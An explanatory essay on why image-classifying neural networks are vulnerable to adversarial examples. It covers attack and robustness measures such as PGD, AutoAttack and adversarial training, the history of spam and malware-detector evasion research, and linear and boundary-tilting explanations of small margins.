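# Why neural networks are open to adversarial examples, and why robustness lagged behind accuracy

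## What is an adversarial example, and what would make it innate?

An adversarial example is an input designed to make a machine-learning model err. The best-known ones are photographs. OpenAI's *Attacking machine learning with adversarial examples* (2017) reproduces a famous case in which adding a faint, calculated pattern to a picture of a panda makes an image-recognition network label it a gibbon with high confidence, though the picture looks unchanged to a person. Researchers first described such pictures for deep networks in 2013 and have since found them for a wide range of models, including ones that make few mistakes on ordinary photographs.

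Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) reviewed the rival explanations for adversarial examples in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* and found no consensus, then added an explanation of their own. Some researchers think the weakness is innate because it follows from the way people optimise networks, or from the geometry of spaces with thousands of dimensions. Others think it is a fault that better engineering will remove. Judging between these views takes some vocabulary and a little mathematics.

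### How a network labels a picture

A classifier is a function that takes an input and returns a score for each possible label. Its answer is the label with the highest score. Much of the research uses CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes such as cats, airplanes and trucks. Each photograph is 32 by 32 pixels, and each pixel has three numbers, for red, green and blue, so a picture is a list of 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 numbers, each rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. These numbers fix a point in a space with 3,072 coordinates, much as two numbers fix a point on a map. Changing the picture slightly moves the point slightly.

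What the network computes depends on its parameters, often millions of adjustable numbers, which the formulas write together as $\theta$. The loss $L(\theta, x, y)$ measures how badly the network does on a picture $x$ whose right label is $y$. It is close to zero when the network gives nearly all its probability to the right label, and large when it gives that label little. Standard training looks for parameters with a low average loss over $N$ labelled pictures:

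$$\min_{\theta} \; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} L(\theta, x_i, y_i)$$

Standard training uses gradient descent and doesn't account for an attacker. The gradient measures how fast the loss would rise if each parameter increased slightly. The algorithm moves every parameter a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, then repeats with a new batch of pictures.

### A narrow and a broad definition

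In the narrow sense, an adversarial example is a clean picture that the network gets right, changed slightly by an attacker so that the network gets it wrong. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) introduced the term with this meaning, and *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) still required an input "modified very slightly". Ian Goodfellow, who coined the term while helping to write the 2013 paper, later preferred a broader definition, which first appeared in the OpenAI post he co-wrote and covers any input that an attacker has intentionally designed to cause a mistake.

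Goodfellow (2018) points out in *Defense Against the Dark Arts* that, under this definition, an adversarial example doesn't have to be an altered version of a clean original. His photograph of an apple in a mesh bag counts because he deliberately looked for a strange setting. A leading vision model could only tag it "material". An input also counts if it fails to fool the model, since otherwise the error rate on adversarial examples would always be 100%.

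The broad sense is the useful one for security work, and Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) adopt it for that purpose in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*. It is too broad for the question of innateness. As they point out, a clever input may also fool a hand-written program, and camouflage fools people. In the broad sense, then, anything that can make mistakes is open to adversarial examples, and explaining that doesn't take a theory of neural networks. The puzzle is the narrow sense, in which a network labels one picture correctly but fails on a near-copy.

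### How small is a small change?

Two measures of size dominate the literature. The L-infinity norm of a perturbation $\delta$ is the largest change to any single coordinate, and the L2 norm is the ordinary straight-line length of the whole change:

$$\|\delta\|_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i|, \qquad \|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i \delta_i^2}$$

The perturbation budget, $\epsilon$, caps one of these. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) describes a public leaderboard of robust models whose CIFAR-10 budgets of 8/255 in L-infinity and 0.5 in L2 have become standard. Image files store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so a budget of 8/255 lets the attacker change each of the 3,072 values by up to eight levels, about 3% of the range. The two norms allow quite different changes to an image. Changing every value by the full 8/255 gives an L2 distance of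 about 1.74, more than three times the L2 budget. An attacker with the L2 budget could instead use all of it on one value and shift that value by half its range.

*Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) disputes that 8/255 is small, arguing that even simple detection algorithms spot changes of this size almost perfectly, so such attacks would rarely succeed in practice. That is a fair objection about security, but it matters less for the question of why networks err at all. Goodfellow defends norm limits because they supply the right label for a new picture without a human judge, since any picture close enough to a labelled cat is still a cat. His case never depended on the changes being invisible. He calls the set-up a toy game, good for basic research but remote from most real attacks.

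### The attack as a formula

An attacker can reuse the machinery of training. Mądry, Belyaeva and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples and Misclassification Attacks*, a set of lecture notes, put the two problems side by side. Training holds the pictures fixed and adjusts the parameters to lower the loss. An attack holds the parameters fixed and adjusts the picture to raise it:

$$\max_{\delta \in \mathcal{S}} \; L(\theta, x + \delta, y)$$

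Here $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of allowed perturbations, for instance all $\delta$ with $\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon$. Exact solutions are out of reach for large networks, so attackers climb step by step. The standard method, projected gradient descent (PGD), takes the gradient of the loss with respect to the picture, moves each coordinate a small distance $\alpha$ in whichever direction raises the loss, and pulls back any coordinate that has left the allowed range:

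$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+\mathcal{S}}\big(x^t + \alpha \,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y))\big)$$

$\Pi$ stands for the pulling back, and $t$ counts the steps. A single step of size $\epsilon$ is the fast gradient sign method, which takes less compute and is usually weaker. An attack is untargeted if any wrong label will do, and targeted if it aims at one chosen label, for example to pass a face-recognition gate as a particular employee.

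### Measuring robustness

Clean accuracy is the share of unmodified test pictures that a model labels correctly. Robust accuracy is the share that it labels correctly under every allowed perturbation. Since "no change" is one of the allowed perturbations, robust accuracy can never exceed clean accuracy. On the RobustBench leaderboard for CIFAR-10, a network with standard training has 94.78% clean accuracy and 0.0% robust accuracy at 8/255.

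Croce and colleagues note that computing exact robust accuracy is NP-hard even for single-layer networks, which means that no known method does it efficiently as the problem grows. Since researchers can't check every perturbation, they attack each test picture and report the share that the network still classifies correctly. A successful attack proves that the network can be fooled on that picture, but a stronger attack might succeed where this one failed, so the published figure is an upper bound on the true robust accuracy.

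The bound can be badly loose, even without a clever defence. Croce and Hein (2020) give an example in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*. Multiplying all of a network's scores by a large constant changes none of its labels, but it makes the usual loss so flat around confident answers that the gradient rounds to zero in the computer's arithmetic. PGD then has no direction to climb, so the network looks robust.

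Their remedy was AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks. Two are versions of PGD that set their own step sizes, and one of these uses a loss that is unaffected by rescaling the model's outputs. The third searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the predicted label, and the fourth, Square Attack, works without gradients. Each attack runs only on the pictures for which the earlier ones failed. In tests on more than 50 published models, robust accuracy under AutoAttack was more than 10% lower than reported for 13 of them.

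Croce and Hein offered AutoAttack as a minimal test, not as the ultimate attack, and entries on RobustBench support this. Further attacks lowered one defence's measured robust accuracy from 75.28% to 73.10% and another's from 18.50% to 7.40%. Attacks give an upper bound on robust accuracy, and a mathematical certificate gives a lower bound. One small network has a proven robust accuracy of 32.24% and scores 32.64% under AutoAttack, so its true robust accuracy lies between those figures, though its clean accuracy is only 44.73%.

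### Training against the attack

Defenders can put the attack inside the training objective. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the goal as a min-max problem:

$$\min_{\theta} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}} \Big[ \max_{\delta \in \mathcal{S}} L(\theta, x+\delta, y) \Big]$$

$\mathcal{D}$ is the distribution of pictures and their labels, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over it. The inner maximisation is the attack described earlier. The outer minimisation finds the parameters that give the lowest average loss on the worst allowed version of each picture.

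Adversarial training approximates this by repeatedly running PGD on a batch of pictures against the current network, then updating the parameters by gradient descent on the perturbed pictures. By Danskin's theorem, the gradient at the worst-case picture is a valid direction for the whole problem. Real networks don't meet the theorem's smoothness conditions, but the loss still fell steadily in the 2017 experiments. The method greatly raises robust accuracy but leaves it well below clean accuracy.

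### Transfer between models

PGD needs full access to the network, which researchers call the white-box setting. An attacker without that access can often succeed by training a substitute model, making adversarial examples for it, and sending them to the real target. This works when examples made for one model also fool another, which is called transfer.

Goodfellow reports that adversarial examples transfer even between entirely different kinds of learning algorithm, such as support vector machines and decision trees. In his clearest example, two simple linear classifiers learned to tell handwritten 3s from 7s on different subsets of the data and ended up with similar weights, and so with similar adversarial examples. He also reproduces an experiment by Liu and colleagues in which pictures built to fool four large networks reduced the accuracy of a fifth, which wasn't used to make them,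 to between 0% and 6%. The changes to the pictures were fairly large, with a root-mean-square average of about 17 levels out of 255.

### What "innate" could mean

People who call adversarial examples innate may be making any of three claims, and evidence for one is not automatically evidence for the others.

The geometric claim is that in a space of thousands of dimensions, every classifier accurate enough to be useful has errors a short distance from most inputs, however it is trained. The accuracy condition is needed because a classifier that answers "cat" to everything has no adversarial examples, and its robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 equals its clean accuracy, 10%. A theorem would support the claim if real photographs met the theorem's assumptions and the distance it gave were no larger than perturbation budgets like 8/255. A single classifier with both high clean and high robust accuracy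 on the same pictures would refute it. Human vision looks like a candidate, since the perturbations that fool networks do not fool people, as Salvatore and colleagues remark. But this evidence is inconclusive, because nobody can run PGD on a person, and Gilmer and colleagues cite work in which small perturbations may have fooled people who had little time to look.

According to the training claim, accurate and robust classifiers exist, but standard training does not reach them. In the simplest version, given in the lecture notes by Mądry and colleagues, the training objective takes no account of an adversary, so there is no reason to expect it to produce robustness. That explains why training might miss robust networks, but hardly why it misses them so regularly, since a process that ignores robustness should sometimes produce it by chance. A fuller version has to identify what leads gradient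 descent to the fragile networks among all those that fit the data. Evidence for the claim would be a robust network that standard training fails to find, even though it has the same architecture and an equally low loss on the same training pictures. If changes to the training algorithm never altered robustness, that would count strongly against the claim.

According to the feature claim, standard training works as intended. Some patterns in photographs predict the label on ordinary data, even though a small perturbation can reverse them. A network that uses these non-robust features classifies more pictures correctly, so minimising the loss encourages their use, and making the network robust lowers its clean accuracy. One test would be to train a network on pictures in which only such patterns point to the label, then measure its accuracy on ordinary photographs. If the patterns were meaningless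 noise, it would do no better than chance. A drop in clean accuracy under adversarial training would also fit the claim, but it is weaker evidence, because a network that is too small or a shortage of training pictures could produce the same drop.

All three can be true to some degree if the geometric claim is limited to some distances and some data and doesn't cover every classifier.

### What a bug would look like

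"Bug" is as loose a word as "innate". Most literally, it means a coding error in some widely used program. If such an error caused adversarial examples, networks that other people wrote with other software would not be vulnerable to them, and it would be very hard to understand why the examples transfer to decision trees.

Overfitting is a more serious candidate explanation. An overfitted network has learned accidental features of its training sample. If this caused adversarial examples, two networks trained on separate samples should have different weak points, adversarial examples should rarely transfer between them, and more data should steadily remove the problem. The linear classifiers for 3s and 7s showed the opposite, although a deep network has far more capacity to overfit.

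In 2013, Szegedy and colleagues guessed instead that adversarial examples are rare blind spots. They pictured low-probability "pockets" that random sampling around a picture almost never hits, but that are scattered so densely that one lies near almost every picture. They compared these pockets to the rational numbers. Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, build a classifier from this comparison. It gives the right answer for every irrational number and the wrong answer for every rational one. A number drawn at random is almost certainly irrational, so a test finds no errors, yet there are rational numbers arbitrarily close to every number. Such a classifier can exist, but Tanay and Griffin object that the analogy doesn't explain how training would produce anything so strange.

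If adversarial examples sit in tiny, isolated pockets, a slight random nudge to one should usually restore the right label. Wide, connected regions of error would count against the pocket idea. Random noise seldom fools a network, but that does not settle the matter, because a wide region that extends in only a few of several thousand directions would be just as hard to hit by chance. The lecture notes by Mądry and colleagues cite a count by Tramèr and colleagues, who found about fifty mutually perpendicular directions in which a change fooled the network. The region they span is a small share of the space but much larger than a tiny pocket.

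## Why did the field turn to attacks only after accuracy was high?

Most researchers took up robustness later than accuracy, and it turned out to be harder to achieve. The history up to 2014 explains the late start but not the difficulty, since a neglected problem may still be easy to solve.

Goodfellow gives the best-known explanation for the late start. In a 2018 lecture, he argued that most researchers used to find adversarial examples uninteresting because machine learning was difficult even on ordinary test data, where "mistakes were the rule, not the exception". His earlier article, *Deep Learning Adversarial Examples*, says that "nearly any input could fool an object recognition model". In his account, this changed in about 2013, when models reached human-level scores on several benchmarks and an engineered mistake began to look odd.

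### How accurate were the models?

Entrants in the annual ImageNet contest trained their models on about 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 categories, and an answer counted as right if the true label was among the model's five guesses. Russakovsky and colleagues (2014), who ran the contest, give the results up to 2014 in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*. The 2015 figure comes from a textbook, *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026).

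| Year | Winning entry | Top-5 error |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | NEC (hand-designed features) | 28.2% |
| 2011 | XRCE (hand-designed features) | 25.8% |
| 2012 | AlexNet (deep network) | 16.4% |
| 2013 | Clarifai (deep networks) | 11.7% |
| 2014 | GoogLeNet (deep network) | 6.7% |
| 2015 | ResNet (deep network) | 3.57% |

The organisers changed some categories before 2012, so the first two rows are only roughly comparable with the rest. The trend fits Goodfellow's account, though "the rule" overstates it a little, since even the 2010 winner was right more often than wrong. But allowing five guesses is lenient. One of the best single networks of early 2015 had a top-5 error of 5.71%, but its first guess was wrong 21.59% of the time.

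Goodfellow's date is less certain. The usual figure for human error on ImageNet is 5.1%, less than half the winning error rate in 2013. The first published result below 5.1% was 4.94%, in *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* (February 2015). The 2026 textbook wrongly lists ResNet as the first. The human figure is itself rather uncertain, because it comes from one annotator, who practised on the validation pictures and then labelled 1,500 test pictures. With that sample, the standard error is about 0.6 percentage points, so a lead of 0.16 points means very little. A second annotator got 12.0% wrong, and by that standard the 2013 winner had already matched human performance.

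Such a score is also an imperfect measure of how well a network sees compared with a person. ImageNet has 120 breeds of dog, which most people can't tell apart, and Goodfellow's example of an obscure category is the dhole, an Asian wild dog. *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* includes a warning that its result does not make machine vision better than human vision in general. Its network still missed 38% of the pictures labelled "spotlight", some of them easy for a person. The labels are unreliable too. In *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (2020), annotators chose another label at least as often as the official one for nearly 40% of the pictures. In *When does dough become a bagel?* (2022), which used corrected labels, models beat the best human labeller over all categories combined, but the human was still slightly ahead on everyday objects.

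The date "about 2013" fits narrower tasks better. *Multi-column Deep Neural Networks for Image Classification* (Cireşan, Meier and Schmidhuber, 2012) reported near-human accuracy on handwritten digits and half the human error rate on traffic signs. On handwritten Chinese characters, a network in *Multi-Column Deep Neural Networks for Offline Handwritten Chinese Character Classification* (2013) had an error rate of 4.21%, compared with a measured 3.87% for people. Machines caught up with people at different times on different tasks, and on ImageNet, the benchmark that drew the most attention, they did so closer to 2015.

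### What the benchmarks rewarded

Researchers had a principled reason for testing on ordinary data. The standard assumption is that training and test examples are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.), meaning that every example comes from the same source and no draw affects another. If that holds, the error rate on a held-out test set is a fair estimate of the error rate on future inputs, and two groups can compare their models with one number. The ImageNet contest compared models this way. Everyone could train on the same pictures, and the organisers kept the labels of the 100,000 test pictures secret. The contest drew 21 teams in its first three years combined, then 36 in 2014 alone.

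Goodfellow, McDaniel and Papernot (2018), in *Making Machine Learning Robust Against Adversarial Inputs*, grant that the assumption helped people to design good algorithms. But it also tacitly ruled out an adversary who alters the inputs. The effect on incentives is easy to write down. If a share $p$ of the inputs comes from an attacker, a model's overall accuracy is

$$(1-p)\,A_{\text{clean}} + p\,A_{\text{attacked}}$$

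where the two terms in $A$ are its accuracy on clean and on attacked inputs. An i.i.d. benchmark sets $p$ to zero. Any defence that costs clean accuracy then loses, however much robustness it buys. Goodfellow works through a case on ImageNet in which a defended network overtakes an undefended one only when attackers supply about 7.1% of the inputs. Even that figure is optimistic, because a stronger attack on the defended network would push it up.

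An attacker can break the i.i.d. assumption by sending unusual inputs, such as a doctored stop sign, so that the test data no longer come from the same distribution as the training data. Held-out test sets rarely reveal the errors these inputs cause. If a certain kind of error occurs on one in a billion ordinary photographs, a test set of 100,000 will almost certainly miss it.

The other way is to send one mistake repeatedly, so the inputs are no longer independent. Goodfellow calls this a "test set attack". Suppose a filter is right on 99% of ordinary inputs. An attacker who can see its answers needs about a hundred tries, on average, to find an input that it gets wrong. The attacker can then send that input every time, which raises the filter's error rate on this traffic to 100%. Robustness to small changes would not prevent this, because the attack doesn't require any perturbation.

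### Spam filters had attackers from the start

The i.i.d. assumption was never plausible to people who built spam filters, because spammers rewrite their messages to get through. In 2004, Dalvi and colleagues, followed closely by Lowd and Meek, showed that a few changes to an email could fool a linear spam filter while leaving the message readable. Biggio and Roli's ten-year review of the field, *Wild Patterns*, traces adversarial machine learning to this work, not to 2014 as is commonly believed.

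A linear spam filter gives each word a weight and adds the weights up. A spammer can evade it with the fewest changes by starting with the words that carry the largest weights, misspelling those that suggest spam and adding those that suggest legitimate mail. Before 2010, researchers already had a rough countermeasure. They trained the filter to spread its weight more evenly, so that a spammer had to change more words. Barreno and colleagues had sorted attacks into those on training data and those on test data by 2006, and in 2007 NIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences, hosted a workshop on the subject.

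Biggio and Roli have a stake in this version of events, since they did some of the early work. But Goodfellow doesn't dispute the order, and his timeline in *Adversarial Examples and Adversarial Training* (2016) starts with the 2004 spam paper. His explanation therefore applies to researchers in image recognition but not to machine learning as a whole. Security researchers studied evasion years before image classifiers worked well, because they had real opponents.

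By the early 2010s, many of these researchers wrongly suspected that nonlinear classifiers, whose response to a feature depends on the other features, were much harder to evade. In 2013 Šrndić and Laskov tried to get malicious PDF files past a nonlinear detector, and their most aggressive strategy worked for 0.025% of the files. They guessed that the nonlinearity itself protected the detector. Biggio and Roli reply that the attack suited linear classifiers and was too simple for a nonlinear one.

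### The gradient attack of 2013

Biggio, Corona and colleagues, in *Evasion Attacks against Machine Learning at Test Time*, a 2013 paper that they posted again in 2017, built an attack for nonlinear classifiers. Let $g(x)$ be the detector's score for a file $x$, positive for malicious and negative for harmless. Starting from a malicious file $x^0$, the attacker solves

$$x^* = \arg\min_x \; g(x) \quad \text{subject to} \quad d(x, x^0) \le d_{\max}$$

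where $d$ measures distance and $d_{\max}$ is the budget. The method is very nearly the PGD attack of later years. The aim is to get as far past the boundary as the budget allows, since a defender could catch a file that only just crosses it by shifting the threshold slightly.

In the PDF experiments, the researchers represented each file by its counts of about 100 keywords. Removing content can corrupt a PDF, so the attacker could only add keywords. The researchers set each detector's threshold so that it wrongly flagged 0.5% of harmless files. Adding five to ten keywords was then enough to get almost any malicious file past a linear support vector machine, a standard classifier at the time. An attacker without access to the detector did nearly as well by training a copy on only 100 files labelled by the real detector.

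Neural networks at first looked much safer, but only because their scores were almost flat away from the boundary, a false impression of safety that AutoAttack would also expose seven years later. When Biggio and colleagues added a second term to the attack, pulling each file towards known harmless ones, it succeeded far more often. According to *Towards Adversarial Malware Detection* (2018), a review of PDF attacks, these results were the first to show that nonlinear malware detectors were open to evasion.

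The 2013 paper also shows a handwritten 3 that a classifier labels as a 7, though it looks little like a 7. Biggio and Roli later described their digit images as the first adversarial examples of this kind against nonlinear algorithms, but the classifier in that demonstration was linear, and the paper's evidence on nonlinear models comes from its PDF experiments.

### Szegedy and colleagues find the same thing by accident

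According to Biggio and Roli, deep-learning researchers, by contrast, came across adversarial examples while trying to see what networks had learned. Szegedy and colleagues looked for the smallest change that would make a network put a picture in another category. They expected the background or the shape of the object to change, but the changes they found were almost invisible.

For a picture $x$ and a chosen wrong label $l$, they looked for the smallest perturbation $r$ that makes the network $f$ answer $l$:

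$$\min_r \|r\|_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x+r) = l, \;\; x + r \in [0,1]^m$$

The last condition keeps all $m$ pixel values in the legal range. Since nobody can solve this exactly for a deep network, they minimised $c\,|r| + L(x+r, l)$ instead, using L-BFGS, a general-purpose optimisation method. The first term penalises large changes and the second penalises any answer other than $l$. They searched for the constant $c$ that gave the smallest successful change. This method looks for the smallest change that produces a chosen wrong answer, whereas Biggio's attack looks for the most confident error within a fixed limit on the size of the change.

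The attack worked on every picture they tried, across three groups of networks: small ones for the MNIST handwritten digits, AlexNet, and QuocNet, a network of about a billion parameters trained on images from YouTube. With AlexNet, they got the network to label randomly chosen pictures "ostrich". The average distortion over 64 examples was about 0.0065 on a scale from 0 to 1, or less than two of the 255 brightness levels. Random noise was much less effective. One digit classifier still got 51% right under noise so heavy that a person could hardly read the digits, but 0% under adversarial changes about one-sixteenth as large.

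"Intriguing properties of neural networks" measured transfer only on MNIST. In its most informative test, it split the 60,000 training digits into halves, trained networks on each, and tested each network on adversarial examples made for a network trained on the other half.

| Test digits | Error of networks trained on the other half |
|---|---|
| Unaltered | 2.0–2.1% |
| Random noise, size 0.1 | 2.6–2.8% |
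| Adversarial, smallest size that fools the original network (about 0.06) | 5.1–8.2% |
| Adversarial, enlarged to 0.1 | 22–50% |

The first evidence of transfer was thus fairly modest. With the smallest perturbations, more than nine in ten of the examples failed to fool a network trained on different data. Enlarged perturbations fooled it far more often, while noise of the same size had almost no effect, which is evidence against overfitting as the explanation.

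Szegedy and colleagues also calculated an upper limit on how much each layer of AlexNet could stretch a small difference between two inputs. The limits for the eight layers range from 2.75 to 11 and multiply to roughly 790,000 for the whole network. They point out that a large limit doesn't prove that adversarial examples exist, although a small one would have ruled them out. The next year, *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) offered a simpler explanation, that networks respond too linearly to their inputs.

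Goodfellow's thesis needs a change to fit the timing. AlexNet won the 2012 ImageNet competition with three times the human error rate, and Goodfellow's earliest record of Szegedy's work is an email from the same year. A network only had to classify most pictures correctly, even if it did worse than a human, for its failure on a near-copy to be surprising and need an explanation.

For a while, researchers still measured success by accuracy. When Szegedy and colleagues trained a small digit network partly on adversarial examples, the benefit they reported was an error on clean digits of under 1.2%, against about 1.3% with the best standard technique they cited. Goodfellow's early article recommended training on adversarial examples partly because it improved ordinary test scores. Researchers soon began to study robustness for its own sake. Biggio and Roli counted more than 150 papers on countermeasures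 and related questions in the two years before their 2018 review, yet in July of that year Goodfellow, McDaniel and Papernot could still point to few strong defences.

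## Why can many tiny changes flip a network's answer?

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy argued in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that a network is fragile because it behaves too much like a weighted sum. A weighted sum of thousands of numbers can change a great deal when each number changes slightly. Researchers had earlier guessed that the complexity of deep networks caused the fragility.

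### A weighted sum with 3,072 terms

A linear classifier multiplies each input value $x_i$ by a weight $w_i$ and adds up the products. Suppose it answers "cat" if the total is positive and "truck" if it is negative. An attacker who may change each value by at most $\epsilon$ changes the score by

$$w\cdot\delta = \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\,\delta_i$$

The attacker can choose every term separately. To push the score down as far as possible, they lower each value that has a positive weight by the full $\epsilon$ and raise each value that has a negative weight. To push it up, they do the reverse. The worst perturbation is therefore $\epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(w)$, up or down, and it shifts the score by

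$$\epsilon\sum_{i=1}^{n}|w_i| = \epsilon\,\|w\|_1$$

where $\|w\|_1$, the L1 norm, is the sum of the absolute weights.

A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 values. Suppose an attack can change each value by up to 8/255, and the weights all have the same size $m$, some positive and some negative. The attack can then shift the score by 3,072 × 8/255 × $m$, or about $96m$, although no single value contributes more than about $0.03m$.

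If each value instead moves up or down by 8/255 at random, most of the contributions cancel. A sum of $n$ random signs typically has a size of about $\sqrt{n}$, so the noise shifts the score by only √3,072 × 8/255 × $m$, or about $1.7m$. The attack is therefore about 55 (√3,072) times as strong as random noise of the same size. Unequal weights reduce the ratio a little, to about 44 if they follow a bell curve. The result is the same when the L2 norm limits the change. The best direction for the attack is then $w$ itself, and a random direction of the same length typically shifts the score $1/\sqrt{n}$ as much. This explains why random noise had little effect in the 2013 experiments.

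### One step along the gradient

A deep network is not a weighted sum, but close to a given picture its loss may look like one:

$$L(\theta, x+\delta, y) \approx L(\theta,x,y) + \delta\cdot\nabla_x L(\theta,x,y)$$

The gradient now plays the part of the weights, so the same reasoning gives the worst perturbation as

$$\delta = \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x,y)\big)$$

This is the fast gradient sign method, the one-step version of PGD. For logistic regression, a standard linear classifier for two classes, it finds the exact worst case.

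The method also tests the explanation. If the loss curved sharply within a distance of $\epsilon$, a single straight step would often miss. In 2014 it mostly hit:

| Model | Pictures | $\epsilon$ | Error under attack | Average confidence when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | MNIST, 3s and 7s only | 0.25 | 99% | – |
| Softmax (linear, ten classes) | MNIST | 0.25 | 99.9% | 79.3% |
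| Maxout network | MNIST | 0.25 | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| Convolutional maxout network | CIFAR-10, rescaled | 0.1 | 87.15% | 96.6% |
| Shallow RBF network | MNIST | 0.25 | 55.4% | 1.2% |

Each unit in a maxout network outputs the largest of several weighted sums. An RBF unit responds only to inputs near one stored point. On MNIST, each pixel can change by up to a quarter of the brightness range, which the paper justifies by noting that the digits are almost pure black and white and stay readable. The CIFAR-10 limit applies to rescaled pictures, so neither limit is comparable with 8/255. On ImageNet, changing each pixel by the smallest difference an 8-bit image file can record was enough to change the network's answer for the demonstration picture.

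Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy also varied $\epsilon$ continuously along the attack direction for one digit. The network's scores changed almost linearly with $\epsilon$, and the wrong answers persisted over a wide range of step sizes. This is evidence against the idea that adversarial examples lie in tiny pockets scattered like the rational numbers. If the loss is roughly linear, a long enough step in any direction at an acute angle to the gradient will cause an error, so the errors fill broad regions.

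Broad regions also make transfer less surprising. Averaging the outputs of twelve maxout networks barely helped. Examples made for just one of them gave the whole group an error rate of 87.9%. In the paper's tests on examples made for a maxout network, that network and a linear softmax classifier chose the same wrong answer 84.6% of the time when both got a digit wrong. The figure for the maxout and RBF networks was 54.3%. So the deep network shares many of its mistakes with a linear one, though that would also happen if both had learned the same fragile patterns from the data.

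A maxout network trained with random noise of size 0.25 still got 86% to 90% of attacked digits wrong, about as many as one trained without noise. Adversarial training with the fast gradient sign method cut the figure to 17.9%. The square root of the dimension explains the difference, since random noise almost never points near the worst direction. But the 17.9% was too optimistic. Mądry and colleagues later found that networks trained this way still failed against multi-step attacks.

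The paper's boldest claim is that "models that are easy to optimize are easy to perturb." Designers make networks nearly linear on purpose, because gradient descent works better on them. The most common unit, the ReLU, passes positive numbers on unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Older sigmoid units have an S-shaped response, but designers tune them to stay near its straight middle part. RBF networks lose confidence when an attack fools them, but they generalise poorly. The deeper, more strongly curved models that the researchers tried either remained vulnerable to the attack or failed to fit the training data.

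The paper carefully limits this claim to training. A network with a hidden layer and enough units can represent a robust function, even though a linear classifier often can't. The failed attempts to train one in 2014 were weak evidence that nobody could. Adversarial training later produced much more robust networks with the same ReLU units, so their straight-line responses do not make fragility inevitable.

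### Linear classifiers that resist

Tanay and Griffin objected that the argument considers only how the attack's effect on the score grows with the number of inputs, when the score itself may grow just as fast. If a larger picture has the same mix of pixel values and weights, $w\cdot x$ rises in proportion to $w\cdot\delta$, so the extra pixels don't make the answer easier to flip.

They tested this on handwritten 3s and 7s by enlarging the pictures from 28 × 28 to 200 × 200 pixels, about fifty times as many inputs. A linear support vector machine had an error rate of 2.7% at both sizes. To fool it on 99% of the digits, they needed perturbations with an L2 length of 4.6 on the small pictures and 31 on the large ones, a typical change of about 0.16 per pixel in both cases. The attack was no less visible in the higher dimension, which refutes the claim that high dimension is enough by itself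 to let tiny changes flip the answer. But enlarging a digit adds hardly any new detail, so the test gives little evidence about pictures that are more detailed as well as larger.

They also built a linear problem with no adversarial examples. Each picture is 100 × 100 pixels, with random noise in the left half. The right half is all black in one class and all white in the other. A support vector machine learned to ignore the left half and weight every pixel on the right equally. An attacker who follows the gradient turns the black half grey and then white, so the picture has clearly changed by the time the classifier changes its answer. The attacker has to alter each of the 5,000 useful pixels by 0.5, about sixteen times the usual limit of 8/255.

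The missing condition is easy to state. With a bias term $b$, a linear classifier changes its answer only if

$$\epsilon\,\|w\|_1 > |w\cdot x + b|$$

The square root of the dimension measures how much more an attack changes the score than noise does, but not the margin the attacker has to overcome, which is the size of the clean score compared with the weights. In the black-and-white problem, every useful pixel pushes the score in the same direction, so the margin is very large.

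Tanay and Griffin's own proposal, boundary tilting, explains how an accurate classifier can have a tiny margin. Natural pictures vary a lot in some directions and hardly at all in others. Suppose that two classes differ along a direction $u$, and that no picture varies much along a perpendicular direction $z$. Now tilt the classifier by an angle $\varphi$:

$$w = \cos(\varphi)\,u + \sin(\varphi)\,z$$

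Real pictures have almost nothing along $z$, so the new score is roughly the old one multiplied by $\cos\varphi$. Its sign, and therefore the label, stays the same. But the distance to the boundary is also multiplied by $\cos\varphi$, and the attacker can move a picture along $z$. In one worked example, the variance along $z$ is a millionth of the variance along the main direction. Tilting the boundary from 9 to 81 degrees then changes the label of only 0.2% of the data, but brings the boundary about six times closer to a typical picture.

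Tanay and Griffin attributed the boundary's tilt to overfitting. They replaced 5% of the black-and-white pictures with noise, so that no genuine pattern could account for every label. With suitable regularisation, a penalty that discourages fitting every training example, a support vector machine's boundary tilted about 3 degrees from the ideal. Without regularisation, the machine fitted all the corrupted pictures and its boundary tilted about 87 degrees. Faint, noise-like changes then made it misclassify pictures. Tanay and Griffin suggested that deep networks have the same problem.

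Their own results cast doubt on overfitting as the cause. When they rescaled each pixel of the handwritten digits before training, a common preparation step, and chose the regularisation that gave the best accuracy, the test error fell to 1.2%, but the boundary still tilted by about 85 degrees. Overfitting is a poor explanation for a classifier that is accurate on new digits and still fragile. The transfer of adversarial examples between networks trained on separate data also suggests that overfitting isn't the cause. The geometry of tilting is sound whether or not overfitting causes it.

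The linear account still explains why an attacker's changes are more effective than random noise, and why a single gradient is often enough to find them. It does not explain why margins are small.

### Networks before training

Mathematicians can prove that the margins are small for a large family of networks with random weights, which is how networks start out before training. If such a network is already fragile, neither the data nor gradient descent is needed to explain its fragility.

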